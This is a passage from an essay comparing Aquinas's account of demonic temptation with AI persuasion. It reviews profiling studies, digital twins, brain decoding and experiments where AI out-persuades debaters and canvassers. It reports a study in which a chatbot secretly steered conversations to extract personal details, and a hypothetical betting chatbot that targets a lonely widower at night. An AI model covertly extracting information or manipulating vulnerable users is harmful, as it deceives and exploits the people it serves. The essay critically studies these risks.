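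His successor, Leo XIV (2026), writes more directly about persuasion in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message dated 24 January. He says that chatbots are surprisingly effective at covert persuasion because they continually adapt to the person using them. They imitate feelings and so seem to offer a relationship. Because they are "excessively 'affectionate'" and always available, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He is also concerned about systems that catalogue people's thoughts and surround them with reflections of themselves.

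The pope's message has an account of influence much like Aquinas's, though it does not mention demons. In both, an outsider learns about a person and then influences his feelings, possibly without his noticing. The pope cites no studies for his claim that chatbots persuade well. His only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian, on the image of God. The claim may be true, but readers cannot judge from the message how strong the effect is or whether adapting to the user causes it.

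Other Vatican texts put more emphasis on the people and institutions that gain power through AI. In *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, warns that human action is becoming raw material for others to analyse and shape for political or commercial ends, and that this increases the risk of manipulation (quoted in a Romanian news report, B1 TV's *Vaticanul avertizează asupra riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) dated 15 May 2026, has a section on protecting freedom that covers dependencies and social control. In August, the pope told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

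### Point by point

These writers make only two of the six comparisons below. Kainz compares a computer's stored data with an angel's inborn knowledge, and Jagannathan compares the effects of digital technology with a demon's work on the imagination. The other four extend Aquinas's account in ways these writers do not, though some of the writers supply useful material.

Kainz's comparison needs updating for language models. He was thinking of hard disks, which hold texts that a user can look up. A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to improve its predictions. These are somewhat like the intelligible species that a demon has from the beginning, since both provide general knowledge that helps to interpret a particular person but did not come from him. But in Aquinas's account the species come from God and show things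 as they are, while a model's parameters come from human writing and carry its mistakes and insights.

A language model's parameters also cover free choices, which a demon's inborn species leave out because they represent only things in nature. People often write about what they chose, nearly chose and regretted, and a model can learn from this writing. So Aquinas's reason for thinking that a demon has no likeness of free choices does not apply to a language model. But even if a model has learned how people in debt usually think about money, that does not reveal what a particular debtor is thinking at a given moment.

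The comparison between a demon's long experience and a model's training data is closer, because the demon and the model both predict from past cases that never match a new person exactly. But a demon has watched people when they thought they were alone, while training data contain only what somebody recorded. A demon can also remember one man's whole life, whereas a chatbot has access to a user's history only if the company keeps it.

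Aquinas's demons read the face and the pulse. An AI system works from behavioural data, such as messages, purchases and searches, and perhaps a voice recording or the readings from a watch, so it usually observes the body far less well than a demon would. But it has people's own words, and people tell chatbots things that they would not tell their families. In Aquinas's terms, they are making their thoughts known by an act of will. Their words are still only an effect of the thought, since users can lie or deceive themselves, but "I am going to leave my job" is much more specific than a flushed face.

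Some systems also test their users. A video service can show a user several kinds of clip, record which ones he watches to the end, and show him more of those. Cassian's demons test monks in much the same way. The pope describes a similar method when he refers to the continuous optimisation of personalised interaction, though he does not compare it with anything a demon does.

The comparison is weakest on the means of influence. A demon can make an image appear in the imagination with no outside source, but an AI system has to send words, pictures or sounds through the senses. A person can look away from a screen and usually knows where its content came from, but he has neither advantage with an image that arises inside him. Aquinas does allow demons to use outward objects and appearances, but in those cases they act as human tempters do. AI output mostly counts as public under Jagannathan's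 distinction between public appearances and private visions, even when only one person sees the screen.

This difference matters less once a person has seen or heard the content. A picture on a screen leaves an image in memory that can return later, and an insult can make someone angry for hours. From then on, Aquinas's account of passion applies as it would if a demon had supplied the image.

The demons' malice has no obvious counterpart in AI. Aquinas's demon wants people to sin because it envies them. A trained system has an objective, a score that training is designed to raise, such as the accuracy of its predictions or the time users spend on a site. Leo XIV says that algorithms that maximise engagement reward quick emotions and penalise the slower effort of understanding. In Aquinas's terms, they favour passion over reason, even if nobody wants users to judge badly. A company can also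 give a system a harmless or good objective, such as helping people stop smoking.

Tabaczek (2024) suggests in *Virtuous AI?* that an AI system might have a virtue in a thin sense, meaning a stable and reliable disposition that makes an agent better at something, even though its designer set its goal. By the same reasoning, a system that reliably influenced people for the worse could have a vice in the thin sense. Full moral virtue, for Aquinas, also involves the passions, which AI lacks. Demons lack passions too, but AI would still differ from a demon, whose vice is in its will.

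A demon's malice also limits what it can usefully do, because it wants its victim to sin and sin requires consent. An AI system whose training has favoured longer sessions or larger purchases does just as well if the user has stopped thinking. Since Aquinas holds that nobody can be forced to sin, that user would be free of guilt, but he could still lose his savings.

Finally, Aquinas's demons do only what God permits. The closest equivalents for AI are human laws and the rules companies set for their own systems. Leo XIV asks legislators to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and to curb manipulative content. Laws can do some of this, but lawmakers have limited knowledge, have their own interests, and may act years after a product is released. Aquinas is also confident that God makes up for the weakness of the person under attack, and human law offers no equivalent assurance.

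A believer may answer that providence covers AI as well. Driscoll says nearly this, but his argument is about what God allows demons to do with machines. It gives no reason to expect God to stop a company from using AI to exploit its customers, since on any Christian view God lets people do a great deal of harm to one another.

### Who is the tempter?

Suppose a betting company trains its customer chatbot to get people to increase how much they bet. One customer, a lonely widower, tends to bet late at night after his team has lost. At eleven o'clock the chatbot sends him a friendly message about the match and offers a free bet.

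The main objection to the comparison is that the chatbot is not tempting the widower. Aquinas says that a tempter tests someone for a purpose, and the chatbot has no purposes of its own. The company, which wants the widower's money, is the tempter, and the chatbot corresponds to the purse that the litigant left on the judge's table. Jagannathan warns that people easily credit a tool with the intelligence of those who use it, especially when they cannot see how it works. He wants people to hold the makers of AI to account, and talk of demonic machines could give the makers an excuse. The pope also addresses people, including those who run online platforms and those who develop the models.

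The best reply is that we can explain how influence works without referring to the influencer's inner life. Aquinas's account of how passion affects judgement does not require a demon, and drink, which has no intentions, has some of the same effects. If the message excites the widower and keeps him from thinking about his rent, it does so whether a demon, a salesman or a program wrote it. Likewise, what can be inferred about him from his betting record depends on the record and the method of analysis, and a conscious analyst using the same method would learn no more.

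This reply defends the comparison as an account of influence, but concedes that a chatbot without a will cannot be guilty of anything. The company also differs from the litigant, who chose the judge, the silver and the moment. Perhaps nobody at the company knows that the widower exists, and nobody decided to write to him at eleven. The employees chose the system's objective, and the system found that messages sent at that hour worked.

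Aquinas held people responsible for what their will could have prevented but did not, though he applied this rule to a person's own acts. Extended to what people build, it would make the company responsible for the message if the company could have foreseen that its system would seek out lonely people at night and did nothing to stop it. Leo XIV states more generally that nobody can escape personal responsibility for the future that people are building.

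The reply also has limits, because the widower's beliefs about the influencer's inner life affect how the message works, even if that inner life itself may not. He may answer because he feels that somebody has remembered him. Driscoll's first concern is the illusion that AI knows and cares about people, which he compares to a child's friendship with a doll that the child never outgrows. A demon that pretended to be a friend would rely on the same mistake.

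A persuader's own aims matter more over a long period. Aquinas's demon still wants the same man's ruin even when it withdraws for a time. A chatbot pursues the widower only as long as its training and the company's instructions lead it to, and the company can change both. Knowing the company's plans is therefore more useful than knowing about demons for predicting what he will face next year.

A sceptic might add that if the influencer's nature matters so little, a con man would suit the comparison as well as a demon. He probably would for a single message, but he is less useful as a limiting case because he lacks the demon's experience and sharp perception.

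### Three questions of fact

Philosophers could agree about everything AI systems do to people and still disagree about whether those systems have intellects or wills. But how much we can learn from the comparison depends largely on three questions that researchers can investigate.

The strength of the comparison depends on how much an observer can infer about a person from behavioural data. An AI system that can infer only broad traits is more like the judge's clerk, who has worked with him for years, than like a demon. If it can infer passing moods and unspoken intentions, it is closer to the demon, and Aquinas's view that outward signs never conclusively show what someone is thinking should be reconsidered.

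Cassian and Aquinas assume that knowing about a person makes it easier to persuade him, since their demons study a man to find his weakness. The pope likewise credits chatbots' success to their adapting to each user. But a chatbot might instead persuade people because it has a ready answer to every objection. In that case, its profile of the user would add little, and a demon that studies its victim would be the wrong comparison.

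Writers take different views of people's ability to resist this influence. Driscoll says that the means of resisting temptation have not changed, while Jagannathan thinks that people are losing control of what they attend to and believe. The pope asks for education and regulation, which suggests that he thinks people can learn to resist but should not have to do it alone.

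## How much of a mind can be inferred from behavioural data

Aquinas held that bodily signs reveal thoughts only in a general way, since many different thoughts can quicken a pulse. Behavioural data, such as messages, purchases and clicks, might be more specific, but that depends on whether an observer wants to know a person's lasting traits, passing states or particular thoughts. For example, a widower who bets late at night has been lonely and fond of risk for years, is in lower spirits than usual this evening, and is now thinking that this bet will be his last.

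Most profiling research concerns traits. Aquinas allowed that demons know people's habits and can make good guesses from them, so he would not be surprised if a computer could do the same. Inferring states and thoughts is a harder test of his view.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

Facebook users can Like a page, such as a band's or a brand's. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict personal details such as age, most of which the volunteers had given in questionnaires or on their profiles. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 56,000 Likes, then reduced the columns to 100 components, each of which captures a pattern in what the same people tend to like. They fitted formulas that predict the details from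 each person's scores on those components, and tested the formulas on people whose data they had not used for the fitting.

Some of these signs would not occur to an acquaintance. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay group, so the predictions relied mostly on popular pages such as Britney Spears's. Similarly, Aquinas thought that demons notice signs that human doctors overlook.

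The paper's best-known figures, such as its claim that the method could tell homosexual from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases", are easy to misread. The 88% means that if someone picks one man from each group at random, the program gives the homosexual man the higher score 88% of the time, not that it classifies 88 men in every 100 correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as homosexual, or 43 in every 1,000. A program with a figure of 88% could classify roughly 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 such men, it would then label about 34 of the 43 homosexual men as homosexual, along with about 190 heterosexual men, so most of the men it labelled homosexual would be heterosexual.

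Among the psychological measures, the method did worst at predicting satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that this is because people's answers partly reflect their mood, while Likes build up over a long period and may show only long-term happiness. If so, more Likes would not fully solve the problem, because a long-term record is a poor guide to someone's current mood.

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a computer's predictions from Facebook Likes with judgements by people's Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, while their friends' judgements had a correlation of 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed 70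 Likes to do better than a roommate, 150 to do better than a parent or sibling, and 300 to do better than a spouse. The average user had about 227, so the computer would typically have done better than a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

Other studies have mostly found weaker results. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which social media data predicted the Big Five personality traits with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. These traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

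### What a correlation of 0.56 means

A correlation of 1 means that predicted and actual scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the prediction is no help. But a correlation of 0.56 does not mean the prediction is 56% accurate.

Suppose a personality test has an average score of 50 and people typically score about 10 points away from it (a standard deviation of 10). Someone who knows nothing about a woman should guess 50, and his typical error will be 10 points. With a correlation *r* between predicted and actual scores, the share of the variance that the prediction explains is *r*². For 0.56 that is about 0.31, or 31%. Variance is in squared units, however, so to find the typical error in points one takes the square root of what remains:

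10 × √(1 − 0.56²) ≈ 8.3 points

The typical error has shrunk from 10 points to 8.3, or by about 17%.

If the woman's Likes give her a predicted score of 56, she is in roughly the top sixth of predictions. But assuming the scores follow a bell curve, her actual score has only about a two-in-three chance of lying between 47 and 64, and about a one-in-four chance of being below average. By the same calculation, her friends' judgement, with a correlation of 0.49, reduces the error by about 13%. The computer does better than her friends, but neither predicts her personality at all precisely.

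Some of the remaining error comes from the questionnaire. When people took the openness test in the 2013 study twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50, and Likes predicted openness almost as well, at 0.43. The prediction may therefore be closer to the person's real character than the raw figure suggests. But 0.50 is a low correlation for a repeated test, which makes it easier to match.

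### Facts about a writer

Language models have made it possible to profile people without first collecting data on thousands of others. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models comments from 520 profiles on the discussion site Reddit and asked for eight attributes of each writer, including age, location, occupation and income. One writer complained of always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 gave the writer's location as Melbourne because drivers there use that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time.

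These figures measure agreement with other readers, not with the people who wrote the comments. Staab and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could search the internet for the harder cases. They found 1,184 attributes, a little over a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight for each of 520 people). The study shows that when a careful reader can work out a fact from someone's comments, a model usually can too, at about a hundredth of the cost. It does not show that a model can discover 85% of the facts about anyone who writes online.

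Standard tools for removing personal details did not prevent this, because local slang and other small clues remained. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues also had a chatbot secretly steer friendly conversations so that users would reveal more. Cassian's demons scatter suggestions for the same reason. But where someone lives is a fact about his circumstances, and an observer can know it without knowing any of his thoughts.

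### Profiling by current models

Researchers have since tested how well language models judge personality from what people say. Earlier models were modestly accurate. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 based only on people's Facebook posts correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with those people's ratings of themselves.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report better results with seven commercial models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. ("Zero-shot" means that the models were given no examples of the task.) Participants either said whatever came into their heads or recorded short daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with participants' self-ratings about as well as ratings from someone who knows the person usually do, or better. Averaging the models' scores gave the best results. The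 University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, says that there were more than 160 participants and that the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. It also says that the study did not test this comparison, so the benchmark seems to come from other research, on other people.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports a less favourable result. The researchers gave three models interviews in which 518 adults talked about recent stressful and emotional experiences, and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and some were negative. When the researchers repeated the test with one model, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so its errors were mostly not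 random. The questionnaire has only two items for each trait and so measures it roughly, which may explain part of the difference from Wright's result.

In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, the same group (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting a newer model, GPT-5 mini, still gave weak results. But when they trained GPT-4.1 mini on interviews with 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest, it reached correlations of 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness. A correlation of 0.718 explains about half the variance, much more than the result from Likes.

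That figure needs some caution because it comes from the better of two training runs and a test on only about a hundred people. The participants also came from five quite different groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the interview questions varied between groups. A model could learn to recognise firefighters and predict their typical score. It would then do well across the whole sample even if it could predict little about how individual firefighters differ.

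How much a system can infer also depends on how it gets its data. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot that played different roles. The chatbot's personality scores correlated at about 0.44 to 0.45 with people's own scores when its role was to assess them, and correlated least when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet reveals less about themselves than someone who answers questions about their life.

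Passing states are closer to what interested Aquinas. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 people to record a one-minute video each day for at least two weeks, describing that day's most significant event. Six language models scored the transcripts for psychological problems such as anxiety, withdrawal and impulsiveness. The average correlation between these scores and the participants' own reports was 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for differences between each person's better and worse days.

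So the models were better at distinguishing anxious people from calm ones than at detecting whether someone was more anxious than usual on a given day. A correlation of 0.28 explains about 8% of the day-to-day variation. The speakers had been asked to say how they felt, so the models relied partly on what people chose to disclose. An observer with only their purchase records would probably have done worse, though one with more than a minute of speech a day might have done better.

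### Simulating a named person

A more ambitious approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model that is given a great deal of information about one person and is meant to answer questions as that person would. If the twin worked well enough, an observer could find out what that person thinks about a subject without asking him.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, and had a model use each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The early version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. People do not give all the same answers when they take a survey twice, so the researchers calculated this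 figure by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and the simulation matches 68% of her answers, the result is 85%.

In the current version of the paper, which uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, simulations based on both an interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of a person's responses. People matched 79.5% of their own responses two weeks later. Guessing the most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time, and simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and politics, did hardly better, at 60.4%. Using the individual's interview and survey answers therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

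The gain disappeared when Park and colleagues had participants play economic games with money at stake, in which, for instance, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Simulations with the full information made slightly larger errors than those with demographics alone (0.29 against 0.27), while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between one session and the next. A Thomist could cite this only as weak evidence that free choices are harder to infer than opinions, because the simulations also generally chose more like a rational money-maker than people do. Correcting this tendency might improve the predictions without revealing anything new about the individual players.

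A second team, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), tested twins on a much wider range of questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used data from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public collection of answers by more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and habits of reasoning. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on matters such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a certain job, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers.

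Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so the hundreds of further answers made no reliable difference.

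Peng and colleagues also calculated how well the twins predicted who would give higher or lower answers to a given question. Full information helped, but only raised the average correlation to about 0.20, from 0.145 with demographics alone. They point out that the early version of Park's study calculated the correlation across all of one person's answers instead of across people. That correlation can be high without any knowledge of the individual. Nearly everyone rates kindness above cruelty, so if a twin does the same, its ratings will correlate with almost anyone's.

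The two teams' results are less contradictory than they look. Park's interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, and the survey asked about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but a person's opinions on such subjects tend to go together. Peng's team asked about situations that had little to do with the information the twins were given. The current version of Park's study probably also benefits from a newer model. Together the studies suggest that a simulation can fill in missing answers on a subject when it has data on a person's outlook, but does much worse at predicting his response to something new.

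For a similar reason, Aquinas doubted that long experience would let demons foresee free acts. But how consistently people answer does not set a final limit on what an observer could know. If a woman answers a question differently two weeks later because she has quarrelled with her sister, an observer who knew about the quarrel might predict her new answer better than her old answer does.

### Groups and single answers

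Predictions about a group can be accurate even when predictions about its members are not. If a model predicts that 70% of Portuguese pensioners will approve of a policy, and 70% do, it is right about the group. It may still be unable to predict whether a particular pensioner will approve.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups answer opinion questions without using interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted the direction in which groups differ 84.3% of the time. On questions left out of its training, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to match its predicted spread, compared with about 5.6% if the national figure had been used for every group. These are good predictions about groups, but they don't show how any one person would answer.

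Digital twins sometimes get even averages wrong. In Peng's study, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculate that estimating an average from the twins was about as accurate as asking ten people.

The difference between predicting how a group will behave and predicting what one person will do matters when comparing AI with demons. A betting company can profit from knowing that lonely men tend to bet more after a defeat, even if many of its predictions about particular men are wrong. Aquinas's demon wants to ruin a particular man, so being right on average is not enough.

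The table applies the earlier calculation to the main correlations. The calculation assumes that each prediction has been rescaled to fit the scores as well as possible. A model's raw answers often fit less well.

| What the prediction concerned | Source | Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, from Likes | Youyou and colleagues | 0.56 | 31% | 17% |
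| Personality, from friends' judgement | Youyou and colleagues | 0.49 | 24% | 13% |
| Best single item, from interviews, untrained model | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | 0.27 | 7% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness, from interviews, trained model | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 0.72 | 52% | 30% |
| Differences between people, from diaries | Ringwald and colleagues | 0.42 | 18% | 9% |
| One person's changes from day to day, from diaries | Ringwald and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% | 4% |
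| Answers to new questions, from digital twins | Peng and colleagues | 0.20 | 4% | 2% |

### Decoding the brain

A Thomist can easily explain why clicks and diaries reveal so little of what someone is thinking. Such data record what people do and say, and many thoughts lead to neither. Brain scans are harder for him to explain, because they can register activity in a person who is lying still and has told nobody what they are thinking.

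Researchers train programs called decoders on brain scans of people listening to speech or looking at pictures. A decoder learns which patterns of activity go with which words or images, and researchers then use it to try to reconstruct words or images from new scans. How far this challenges Aquinas depends partly on what the decoder reconstructs. If a man is looking at a photograph of a purse and the decoder produces a picture of a purse, the picture shows only what anyone standing next to him could see. Reconstructing a purse that he was only imagining would be more impressive, but Aquinas already allowed demons some knowledge of the imagination, so a Thomist could accept this too.

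Silent speech is a harder case for the Thomist. A mental picture, as Aquinas pointed out, does not affirm or deny anything, but a sentence does. If a judge silently says "I will keep the silver" and a decoder recovers those words, it has recovered an affirmation, which is much more than a picture.

The Thomist can reply that silent words are still images, namely images of sounds, and that people can run through a sentence without meaning it. The judge may be remembering what the last corrupt judge said, or trying out the idea before he rejects it. This reply is fair, but people often do mean what they say to themselves, and an observer who could hear the judge's silent speech all evening could usually tell whether he was serious.

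Decoding also depends on the subject's cooperation. A decoder generally works best on someone whose own scans helped to train it. Collecting those scans can take hours, though using other people's scans as well can shorten the process. An unwilling subject can spoil a scan by moving his head, and may be able to mislead a language decoder by silently counting or telling himself a different story. Since turning one's mind to something else is an act of will, a Thomist might say that a person can still use his will to keep his thoughts hidden.

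This defence is weaker than it seems. A man who counts to hide his plans has stopped thinking about them for the moment, so the decoder has not missed a thought that was there. Aquinas claimed that a thought is hidden even while the person is thinking it. To support that claim, a decoder would have to fail on someone who was thinking freely about a subject without trying to distract himself. The need for training does not help the Thomist much either, because it may be only a limitation of present equipment.

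Aquinas has a better answer, based on how brain decoders learn. Researchers have to know what people were hearing, seeing or thinking before they can match it with a pattern in the brain, and they get this from the material they present or from what people tell them. The decoder then infers the likely mental state from a physical effect, as a doctor does from a pulse. For Aquinas, this is knowledge of a thought through its effects, however detailed it becomes.

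### What would count against Aquinas

That answer would apply even to a decoder that never made a mistake, because it would still be inferring thoughts from the brain. A decoder's accuracy therefore has no bearing on Aquinas's claim that only God and the thinker know a thought as it is in the mind.

His other claim, that signs give only general knowledge of what someone is thinking, can be tested. In one possible experiment, the judge would silently decide whether to keep a purse or return it. He would picture the same purse in both cases, stay still and silent, and make the choice many times with different gifts. If a decoder identified his decision 60% of the time, it would show that decisions leave some physical trace, but Aquinas could still call this a conjecture. If the decoder was right nearly every time, the claim would be hard to defend, at least for choices between two known options.

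A stronger result would be a decoder that worked on people who had not helped to train it, and recovered what a person was thinking about a subject that he, not the experimenters, had chosen. It would also have to tell whether he accepted or rejected the thought. If a machine could do this reliably, signs would give particular knowledge, and Aquinas would have been wrong about how much an observer of the body can learn.

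More accurate personality scores or better predictions of what people will do would not have the same effect, since Aquinas already accepts that a good observer can judge personality and predict behaviour. When a user types a secret to a chatbot, the chatbot learns only what the user chose to tell it.

The poor results of digital twins do not confirm Aquinas's view either. He thought a demon could distinguish passions far more finely than any doctor, while the diary study found that language models have difficulty judging even how anxious someone is from one day to the next. Because these systems cannot yet learn what he thought a demon could know, their failures do not test the limits he set on a demon's knowledge.

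If decoders did become that accurate, a Thomist could give up the claim about signs and keep the one about knowing a thought in itself. He would then have to say whether the will's decisions cause the brain patterns or depend on them. Aquinas's early argument for the privacy of thought requires that the will's movement has no natural cause. A reliable match between decisions and brain activity would not disprove this, because the decision might cause the brain activity. But a non-believer could explain the match more simply by saying that the decision is something the brain does. Someone who thinks, as Scotus reportedly did, that only God's decree hides thoughts would have less to explain.

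## Whether AI out-persuades people, and whether knowing the target helps

An AI system that knows a person only roughly may still be good at changing his mind, if persuasion depends on something else. Experiments now give fairly strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans in typed conversation. They give much less evidence that this advantage comes from knowing the target, as a demon's would.

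### The phrase "superhuman persuasion"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, popularized the phrase "superhuman persuasion" in a social media post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces with the date 25 October 2023. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have some very strange results. About a week later, Fox News reported the post as a warning in Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

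Kokotajlo (2020) raised this worry before the phrase appeared, asking in *Persuasion Tools* whether AI tools for persuasion would improve faster than people's defences against them. He expected slow progress on both sides and some damage to how well people reason together, but not a massive amount. Altman has since said that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

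Part of Altman's prediction was that superhuman persuasion would arrive before general intelligence. A reader commenting on *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that superhuman mathematics will come long before superhuman persuasion. The reader argues that persuading others has helped people reproduce for a very long time, so evolution should have made humans good at it, while there was no similar pressure for mathematics. The reader is unsure, because AI already writes good legal arguments. The argument also applies best to face-to-face persuasion, because our distant ancestors did not type messages to strangers.

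Altman did not say whom AI would have to out-persuade. A reasonable standard is that it changes beliefs or actions more than skilled human persuaders do under the same conditions. For several years, most experiments compared AI with ordinary survey-takers, who had little skill at persuasion and little reason to try hard. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) could therefore conclude only that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments, and that evidence from real life is limited.

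### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people over 18,978 typed conversations. They first released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

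In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the final ratings of people who talked with a persuader and those of the control group. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers instructed them all to argue from facts and evidence.

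The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a sample of ordinary online workers, and the second was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament that 1,154 such workers had entered. The third was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals that every persuader would argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000.

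| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four rows pool the experiments, and AI's own effect in the pooled data is about 13 points. The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Because averages could hide a few very persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in those experiments. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the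 human groups.

People can change their opinion on a rating scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they would donate. The human persuaders were eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser.

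The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain, with a margin of about 3.4p either way. However, the stakes were small, and someone who gives away part of an unexpected pound might still refuse to set up a monthly payment from his own account.

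Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later. One conversation with an AI therefore has a small effect on opinions that lasts for months, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

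The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would have left sooner. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, which presumably matter to much of the skill they learned going door to door. The result supports a claim about persuasion by text, but leaves open how AI would compare with a friend or with a canvasser in person.

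### Speed and volume

The elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and spent about a minute and a half on each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the people and the AI.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how each of their conversations had gone, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

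Making the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly had a much larger effect. When the researchers held it to messages of about 55 words and delays of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on what "the same conditions" means. If speed is part of a persuader's ability, as it is for a chess player in a timed game, AI has passed the best people tested in typed conversation. If the conditions include equal time and length, it has only matched them. The first answer matters more to someone worried about a political campaign, since the campaign has no reason to slow its software down, but the second is more useful for understanding how the persuasion works.

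The AI seems to persuade largely through factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and groups that make more claims also differ in other ways. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only about 7.

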